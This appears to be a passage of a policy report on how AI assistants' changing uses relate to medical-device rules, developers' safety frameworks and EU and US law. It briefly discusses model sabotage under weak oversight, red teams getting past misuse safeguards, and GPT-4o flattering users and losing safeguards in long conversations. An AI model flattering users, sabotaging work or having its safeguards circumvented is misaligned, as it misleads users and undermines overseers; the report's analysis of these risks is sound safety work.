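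The word "solely" leaves some risk. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), a law firm's analysis, notes that knowledge of off-label use can still count alongside other evidence. Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022), from a group that argues for limits on regulation, interprets the FDA's comments to mean that sales and distribution data are not enough by themselves. Usage analytics resemble such data because they also show a company how much demand there is for a use it never advertised.

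Some companies wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), its Federal Register explanation of the new rule. It cited a 1976 congressional report, according to which the government may consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device.

### Assistants that disclaim medical purposes

A developer might say that its assistant is not for medical diagnosis while its own analytics show that a tenth of conversations are about health. According to an FDA paper, software that analyses a particular patient's case and recommends a diagnosis or treatment directly to that patient is a device, and the agency focuses its oversight on such software. Many answers from chat assistants fit that description. But in the same paper, the FDA observes that developers generally don't intend foundation models, the general-purpose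 models behind these assistants, to be devices. In practice, commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

The 2021 rule doesn't guarantee that this will continue. It protects companies that merely know about a use only if the FDA has authorised or exempted the device and the use is by health care providers. A general assistant is not an authorised device, and most people who ask it about symptoms are not doctors. As the rule is worded, the FDA could try to use a developer's knowledge of medical use as evidence of intent, perhaps along with signs that the developer had trained or advertised the assistant for health questions. A court might not accept the argument.

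This possibility discourages developers from studying their traffic carefully, because a regulator might later use the evidence they collect against them, while a developer that never looks has less to disclose. If regulators want developers of general assistants to look for medical use, they may have to offer them protection similar to what makers of authorised devices already have.

A model's output can also take a product outside its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, an app tells users whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. The FDA would normally leave such an app alone because the risk is low. A generative version might go on to recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice and outside the intended use, even though the maker's intention and the user's question are the same.

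By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and none of them was generative. A few generative products have special status that speeds up their review, and others are in a pilot scheme that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one of these uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

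Meanwhile, the agency said in January 2026 that it would ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It also clarified that it does not regulate low-risk wellness products as devices if their makers make no claims about diagnosing or treating disease, according to Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The legal status of these products also depends heavily on what their makers say about them.

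In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that suggests judging risk on two scales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first as how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting entirely on its own, and the second as how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that explains what cholesterol is would rank low on both scales, while one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rank high.

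Generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test exhaustively. The paper therefore proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors are trained and examined. The FDA says the maker would first run the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. Doctors also qualify without having seen every possible case, but they work under supervision at first, whereas a model that passes its tests may reach a million people the next day.

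The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it well afterwards. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative products count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, summarised the responses.

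Accepting more uncertainty at the start is reasonable only if monitoring finds problems quickly. The record of earlier AI devices, most of which do one narrow job such as marking suspicious areas on a scan, gives some idea of how well monitoring works.

### Recalls and testing before authorisation

Ren and colleagues followed all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. Half of the recalls came within about 15 months (458 days) of authorisation.

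The researchers then asked whether devices that had been tested in a clinical setting, in what is called a clinical performance study, fared better. The last column of the table gives their estimate for one typical kind of device, a radiology product that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems. If the statistical model is right, each range in brackets (a 95% credible interval) has a 95% probability of containing the true figure.

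| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled. After adjustment for other differences between devices, their estimated risk was only about a third higher, and the ranges overlap almost completely. The result fits with clinical testing preventing later problems but doesn't establish it. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

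Recalls were most clearly associated with hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Many of the recalls may therefore have had little to do with AI, so the overall recall rate of 4.8% is a poor guide to how often a medical chatbot would need correction.

Problems with how people used a device are more relevant to a usage shift. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 were recalled (38.7%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). The researchers suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike the original ones. After adjustment, a usage problem was associated with roughly three times the risk of recall, though the estimate ranges from just under one to more than ten times.

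Even this doesn't show that usage reports give early warning, because the analysis counted problems reported after the recall, and a safety notice may itself announce the correction. Also, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either MAUDE or the European notices, so anyone relying on those two sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. The search matched devices by name, however, and may have missed some reports.

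### What the reports say, and what they miss

Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise a review of 266 reports about machine-learning devices. It found that 16% of the reports described actual harm, another 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, such as delays, and 4% described near misses. Makers must report serious injuries but only some malfunctions, so the 16% doesn't measure the chance that a failure hurts someone.

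Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products may have had more users, or makers who reported problems more conscientiously, so they weren't necessarily the most dangerous.

The reports lacked much basic information. None included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. About a third had no date. Some of the labels were also misleading. The database recorded two deaths, both involving users of the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. An "injury" from a missed heart problem turned out to involve an analyst's mistake, not a software fault.

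Better forms would fix part of this. A more basic problem is that MAUDE collects individual events, while many AI failures are visible only across a group of patients. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The device is badly wrong, since about 80 should have had the disease. Yet no single case is grounds for a report, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy.

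A change in who uses a device can cause a similar invisible failure. For example, a hypothetical device catches 80% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 80 sick people and 45 healthy ones, so 64% of its alarms are right. A chain of general practices then buys the device for its patients, of whom only 20 in every 1,000 are ill. There it flags 16 sick people and 49 healthy ones, so only about 25% of its alarms are right. The device hasn't malfunctioned, and a doctor who sees one false alarm has no reason to tell the manufacturer.

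Doctors may ignore a useless device, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody has to report that a device is useless. They compare the problem to crime statistics, which can count arrests but not undetected offences.

Under one proposal, makers would tell the FDA every three months about any substantial change in the training data or in the conditions in which people use a device. This would amount to a duty to report usage shifts. Regulators would also encourage active monitoring, because makers can report only the changes they notice.

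Like AI incident databases, MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each product, and better reports can't fix that either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 489 adverse events, all involving just 36 of the 691 devices. We can't tell from the database whether the other 655 were safe, little used or under-reported.

### A sepsis alarm that worked less well in practice

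Some of the best-known evidence of an AI tool failing in hospitals came from outside this reporting system. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many American hospitals, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence about its accuracy.

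In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would get 50%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. At the alarm setting they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised an alarm for 18% of all patients.

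Epic disputed the findings at the time. In 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The correction came after outsiders with access to complete hospital records compared the alarms with what happened to every patient, including those who triggered no alarm. Incident reports could hardly have provided that comparison, because a nurse who gets no alarm doesn't know the model missed something.

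A tool can also get worse in a place where it once worked. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the United States by the Veterans Health Administration, whose alarms became less reliable over time as false positives increased. In another long-running study, of kidney injury prediction, updating the model improved its performance. A regulator that makes every update slow and expensive can therefore leave patients with a worse device.

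### Approving changes in advance

The FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. Ordinarily, a maker must apply again before changing an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. With a plan, the maker's first application describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and how the changes could affect the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

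For example, a company that makes software for reading X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of fractures in a test set that the company keeps separate from the training data. If next year's version finds 88%, the company can't release it under the plan, even if it is better in other ways. Setting the standard in advance helps keep the company from choosing one after seeing the result.

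Covington reports that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them and the FDA wrote formal guidance. They suit software that changes in planned steps. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) contrasts "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, with adaptive ones that keep learning. Device rules have traditionally dealt with locked algorithms, and as of November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any unlocked AI device.

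Products built on someone else's model are harder to fit into such a plan, because the supplier may change the model at any time. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to these updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that foundation model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to refer to in their own applications.

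A change plan covers the maker's changes to the product and normally keeps the device within its existing intended use. In the weighted sum, the plan helps control the failure rates r(u) when a new model arrives, but not the shares p(u).

### How far the comparison holds

Several parts of the medical system could work for general assistants. A legal duty to report would reduce the reliance on journalists. The device rules also offer a useful definition of what to report, which includes malfunctions that hurt nobody but would probably cause serious injury if they happened again. By analogy, a dangerously wrong dose from an assistant would count even if the user noticed the mistake in time.

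There would be too many cases for developers to report individually, except for the most serious. Suppose an assistant handles 500 million conversations a week, 10% of them concern health, and 250 in every million health conversations go wrong. The assistant would produce 12,500 reportable failures a week, whereas Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in 14 years for all the AI devices they studied. A developer would do better to report the failure rate for each kind of use and how it measured that rate.

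Developers are well placed to do this because they can count uses, which medical regulators often can't do and which is necessary for calculating a rate of harm. A chat company can count its conversations about insulin as accurately as its classifier allows, while the FDA often doesn't know how many times a device has been used. But the company seldom learns whether the person who asked about insulin came to harm.

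European-style follow-up could reveal some of those outcomes. A developer could ask a sample of consenting users, some weeks after a health conversation, what they did and how they are now. AISI's trial of personal advice used a similar method with volunteers. Such a study would also show whether people had begun using the assistant for something the developer had not expected, which is one purpose of follow-up under the EU rules.

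The comparison is weakest on intended use. The medical system relies on a narrow statement of what a device is for at nearly every step, including the choice of predicate, the tests, the labelling and the judgement that a use is off-label. If a developer says that its AI assistant is for "help with everyday tasks", almost nothing counts as off-label, and a reviewer can't tell which clinical tests it should have passed. If the developer instead excludes medicine, a tenth of the assistant's traffic may fall outside the stated purpose. Regulators have some experience of this from doctors' off-label use of devices, but those devices have at least been reviewed for their original use.

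Device makers also know more about their users than chat developers do. They know which hospitals bought their product, and a hospital has staff who can be trained, patient records that can be checked and a duty to report. Even so, follow-up often fails. In one report about the glucose monitor, the user refused to help the company investigate, and in another the user didn't reply to the company's repeated attempts at contact. A chat developer would have even more difficulty following up with someone who used a free account once.

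Trained users are not a complete safeguard in medicine either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the advice didn't significantly help.

Finally, medical devices change more slowly than chat products. In a study of FDA-approved radiology AI devices described in the same review, 44.9% had received a software update at some point. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in about three months. For the typical recalled device, it took 15 months to find and correct the fault. If a fault in a chat model took that long to fix, most users would by then be using a later model, which might or might not have the same fault. A developer can still use what it learned about how people use the product, but it has to measure failure rates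 again for each new model.

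## What developers' safety documents and the law require when use changes

European device makers have to look for uses they did not intend. Developers of general-purpose models have weaker duties of this kind, many of which come from their own policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These frameworks are policies for assessing and managing severe risks from the developers' models. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all start from what a model can do, so a new model or a gain in ability prompts a new assessment much more readily than a change in how people use an existing model.

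### Anthropic's thresholds and timetable

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic names four situations in which it thinks a developer needs stronger protections:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
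- it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- it could carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting;
- it can automate the work of top research teams, or speed that work up dramatically.

Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage depends partly on use. A system crosses the sabotage threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has some capacity to act on its own and to deceive. An organisation could therefore cause an existing model to cross the threshold by giving it more work and fewer checks.

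Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic's policy does not require an early review when the public starts using a released model differently, for example if medical questions tripled or customers began to leave Claude's coding agent running overnight.

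The regular reports could cover such a change, but with a delay. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after that date might not appear for about seven months. Even then, it would appear only if it affected one of the catastrophic risks.

Anthropic is stricter about its own use. Its reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

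A reasonable objection to adding more triggers is that frequent testing can leave teams less time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments of a model from three months of accumulated improvements to six because the shorter interval had this effect.

A company can also cross a threshold without releasing anything. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that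 the models of mid-July had met the threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risk was low.

Anthropic has also changed what happens after an assessment. Under the first version of the policy, it committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company no longer promises this unconditionally, because it fears that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

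### What Anthropic assumes about its customers

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) states that the chance of sabotage depends on how models are used. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people closely reviewed a model's work and the model could not reliably do complex tasks, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for its own work and acknowledged that it knew less about how others used the model.

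Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that external use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than internal use, because external use is lower in volume and more conservative. That may be correct, but it is a usage assumption, and customers can make it false. Anthropic's own study of agents found that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new ones. If that pattern reflects growing trust, external use will become less conservative as customers gain experience.

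An assumption can also be false from the start. The February report listed filters that block help with biological weapons among the protections on Anthropic's more capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than the general public, so the gap may have been less dangerous than a similar one in the public's conversations. But anyone who took the February report to mean that the filters covered every conversation was already mistaken when Anthropic published it.

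Incidents can change Anthropic's judgement of risk even though they are not on its list of triggers for an early analysis. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic sometimes assesses a new model's risk by comparing it with a model it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and shows no new worrying alignment properties. This approach saves work, and it is sound if people use the two models in similar ways. However, Opus 5 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at agentic coding, computer use and long office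 tasks. People may give such a model longer jobs with less supervision even if it crosses no new capability threshold.

Anthropic monitors misuse beyond what its catastrophic thresholds cover. Anthropic (2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. Only one of the cases involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Those models were available for only part of the period, so the cases don't show that they are safer. But if Anthropic had monitored only its most capable models, it would have missed most of this misuse.

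At least 200 employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, see Anthropic's full Risk Reports, while the public sees a redacted version. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. METR's later review of automated research also drew on extensive private data.

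### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas in which models might cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach and published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU.

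Events that bring a system under OpenAI's framework include the planned release of a new frontier model, a large advance in what agents can do, and an update that unexpectedly makes a model much more capable. OpenAI must also reassess a model if its earlier reports no longer apply because OpenAI has significantly changed the conditions of release, for example by allowing fine-tuning or adding a major feature.

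This last trigger comes closest to a change in use, but it depends on something OpenAI does. If users find a new purpose for an unchanged product, the framework does not require a new assessment. OpenAI studies ordinary use in far more detail than the framework requires, but its published replays for agents cover internal coding tasks, so they show more about use at OpenAI than about use by its customers.

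Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also addresses severe risks. It identifies capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards. The company promises on its website to watch for these levels throughout a model's life. Checks can therefore continue after release, but they test for capabilities, so a change in use does not trigger a review by itself. It could still lead to one indirectly. Version 2.0, from February 2025, provided for updating a safety case after release through red-teaming and revised threat models (accounts of how people might misuse a system), and a new kind of misuse would be a good reason to revise a threat model.

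The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but with a thin governance section and limited external accountability. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had noticed a change in use and decided it didn't matter.

### Two published safety cases

The frameworks describe how companies make decisions. Two research papers set out in more detail what the argument for a release might look like.

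*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the full version of the template on offensive hacking that AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI produced together. Using this template, a developer lists ways the model could help someone cause serious harm and chooses test tasks to represent each one. The developer then decides how to run the tests and uses the results to support its safety claim.

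The template is an inability argument, so the number of people who ask for help with hacking does not affect it. But it depends on the assumptions that the developer has thought of every important way attackers might use the model, and that the tests give the model tools and human help at least as good as real attackers would provide. Suppose the tests used one copy of a model, and criminals later learned to run a thousand copies that divide up the work. The test results would still be correct, but the developer would have to add this method to its list of possible attacks and run new tests.

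The template shows how to structure an argument but doesn't cover when to revise it. Other researchers later used the template as their example when they proposed a way to update safety cases continuously.

This kind of argument is also becoming harder to make. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it has released. Developers of such models have to rely more on safeguards, and arguments about safeguards involve more assumptions about people.

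*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays a red team to obtain dangerous help from an assistant and measures how much effort this takes. The developer then enters the result in a mathematical model of how many people would attempt the same thing, how many would give up, and how much harm the others might cause.

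The estimate depends on the number, skill and persistence of the people who try. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year want dangerous help. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours and 2% of them persist, 20 succeed. If somebody then publishes a method that takes one hour and 60% persist, 600 succeed, even though the model and safeguards haven't changed.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that continues red-teaming after release. This gives it a running estimate of the risk, which it uses to respond quickly when the risk rises. A change in use can prompt a revision if it affects the number of attackers in the calculation or the effort they need. The safety case covers only deliberate misuse, so the developer would not notice ordinary users adopting the assistant for a risky new purpose.

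### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with uses classified as high-risk.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also consider the number of users. Wider adoption could therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules, whatever people use it for.

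Developers must assess systemic risks from these models' use as well as their development. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The law doesn't specify how to meet these requirements, so the Commission had experts draw up a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

The code requires a developer to explain why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. In safety-case terms, these conditions are known defeaters. The developer must also monitor the model after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

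A developer must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been seriously undermined. The code's examples include a material change in the model's use or in how people build it into other systems, a change in capabilities, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, a developer must generally update the report every six months in any case.

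This is the clearest trigger for a change in use in any of these documents, but it applies only to systemic risks. Every signatory to the code must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, and the law's definition of systemic risk mentions effects on public health. Bad medical advice to millions of people might therefore qualify, but a developer could argue that it does not, and would then have no duty to update its report when health questions increased.

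Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. Under the code, a developer that finds a reasonable likelihood that its model led to a death must send a first report within 10 days. For serious harm to health, the limit is 15 days. A single case is enough to require a report, so the rules cover even everyday use once the developer learns that someone has been badly hurt.

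The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to choose between job applicants, depend more on purpose. The provider has to consider the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then collect data on performance for as long as the system is in service. A company that changes the purpose of a general assistant so that it becomes a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An employer that began ranking applicants with a chat assistant could take on these duties. A newly discovered use would then have direct legal consequences, although mainly for the company that adopted it.

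These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### California and New York

The state laws are closer to the companies' own policies, which GovAI notes served as a foundation for those laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

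When a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These statements record some of the developer's assumptions about use, but the law does not require the developer to correct them if people use the model in another way. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and state what would make them update it. They may list a change in use as a reason to update, but they do not have to.

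Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and one part of it covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes in one of a few specified ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon. This part of the definition would not cover 60 deaths from wrong drug doses in 60 separate homes, but under the European code, each death could require a report.

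New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which will be 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires developers to act solely because a new use is discovered.

| Document or law | Main usage assumption | Monitoring after release | What triggers reassessment | Who sees the result |
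|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and reports | Outside use is more conservative than internal use | Misuse investigations; regular Risk Reports | Three to six months; a more capable or riskier model. *Change in public use: no* | Staff, board and trust; the public, with redactions |
| OpenAI's framework | Release conditions stay as assessed | Usage monitoring as a safeguard | New model, capability gain or changed release conditions. *Change in public use: no* | Internal safety group and leaders; the public, in system cards |
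| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe risk depends mainly on capability | Checks for capability levels | A capability level. *Change in public use: only indirectly* | Mainly internal reviewers |
| Hacking template | Attackers have no better tools or help than testers | None specified | New attack methods or better tools would require it | Whoever reviews the case |
| Misuse example | Number, skill and persistence of attackers | Continued red-teaming | Estimated risk rises. *Change in use: yes, if it affects misuse* | The developer |
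| EU code for general-purpose models | Conditions that the developer must list | Patterns of use; incidents | New capabilities, incidents, usually six months. *Change in use: yes, for systemic risks* | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Data on performance in service | *Changed purpose: yes* | Authorities |
| SB 53 | Published intended uses | Critical incidents | New or modified model; yearly review of the framework. *Change in use: no* | The public; state emergency office |
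| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Critical incidents | Much as in SB 53. *Change in use: no* | The public; state financial regulator |

### Whether the frameworks should cover everyday use

Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

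There are good reasons for this. A developer can withdraw a flattering model within days, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, but withdrawing a model wouldn't stop an epidemic it had helped start. Catastrophic risks also suit inability arguments, which don't require developers to predict who will ask for help.

A rule designed for disasters excludes most harms that people report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Wrong drug doses are plausible and measurable, and they may permanently harm a patient. But a developer could exclude them as neither severe nor new, because each affects one person and people received bad medical advice long before chatbots. The total harm might still be large if an assistant answers tens of millions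 of medical questions a week.

A company's definition of severe harm can determine whether its framework covers a risk such as persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework but dropped it in 2025 because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning. He accepts that society as a whole must respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this does not free OpenAI from responsibility. Fortune (2025) reported that other experts praised the update for its clearer categories and its attention to new threats. Five months after the update, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The European code also requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation.

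If a model persuaded or manipulated people, it would do so in ordinary conversation, so a developer cannot judge this risk well from capability tests alone. The developer also needs to know who talks to the model, for how long and about what. The same is true of the risks from emotional reliance and medical advice.

None of the chat product failures that came to light in 2025 involved crossing a catastrophic threshold. GPT-4o's excessive flattery and the weakening of its safeguards in long conversations both fell outside OpenAI's three tracked categories. Such harms would not fit well into a framework built on capability levels, since almost any chat model can cause them. OpenAI dealt with them separately by changing its release process and left the tracked categories as they were.

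## Building a safety case that can take in new uses

A safety case can go out of date even when the model stays the same, and most developers' frameworks would not require a review when this happens. A developer has four main ways to prepare for new uses. It can argue that the model cannot cause the harm however people use it, restrict use so that the safety case's assumptions stay true, release the model in stages, or revise the safety case as data on use come in. Each works for some changes in use but not others, so a developer would normally combine them.

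### Claims meant to hold for any use

An inability argument about a particular harm doesn't require a forecast of how the model will be used, but the tests behind it have to find the most that the model can do with any user. If they succeed, the argument still holds for that harm when the model is used for new purposes, by new kinds of users, in longer conversations or by determined attackers. Giving the model new tools or more autonomy is harder to cover because it can change what the model can do.

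The main objection to these arguments is that people can make a model more capable after its release without retraining it from scratch. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating new training data. They expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same result. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

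Those models are now old, but later evidence supports the objection for some tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared basic scaffolds with the best ones built by outside developers. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering test by almost 40%. The difference has since narrowed, though this may be because models were approaching the test's maximum score.

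A model can also do better simply because someone pays for it to work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The table shows the average gain from using the larger budget instead of the usual one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
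|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so a developer couldn't use these scores as an upper bound on hacking ability. The software told models when they had succeeded, which makes the exercises easier, but a real intruder can also often see whether an attack has worked. Newer models usually achieved more with large token budgets, so a test with a small budget may underestimate them more than it does older models.

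The flat result for medical conversations suggests that longer work after release would not change the quality of medical advice much, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different set-up might have produced larger gains.

A developer can allow for later improvements by requiring a margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. New models reduce such margins quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend. If a developer's current model can complete tasks a quarter as long as those the developer considers dangerous, its successors would reach the danger level in about nine months at that rate. The safety argument for the current model might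 still hold, but the developer couldn't reuse it for the next one.

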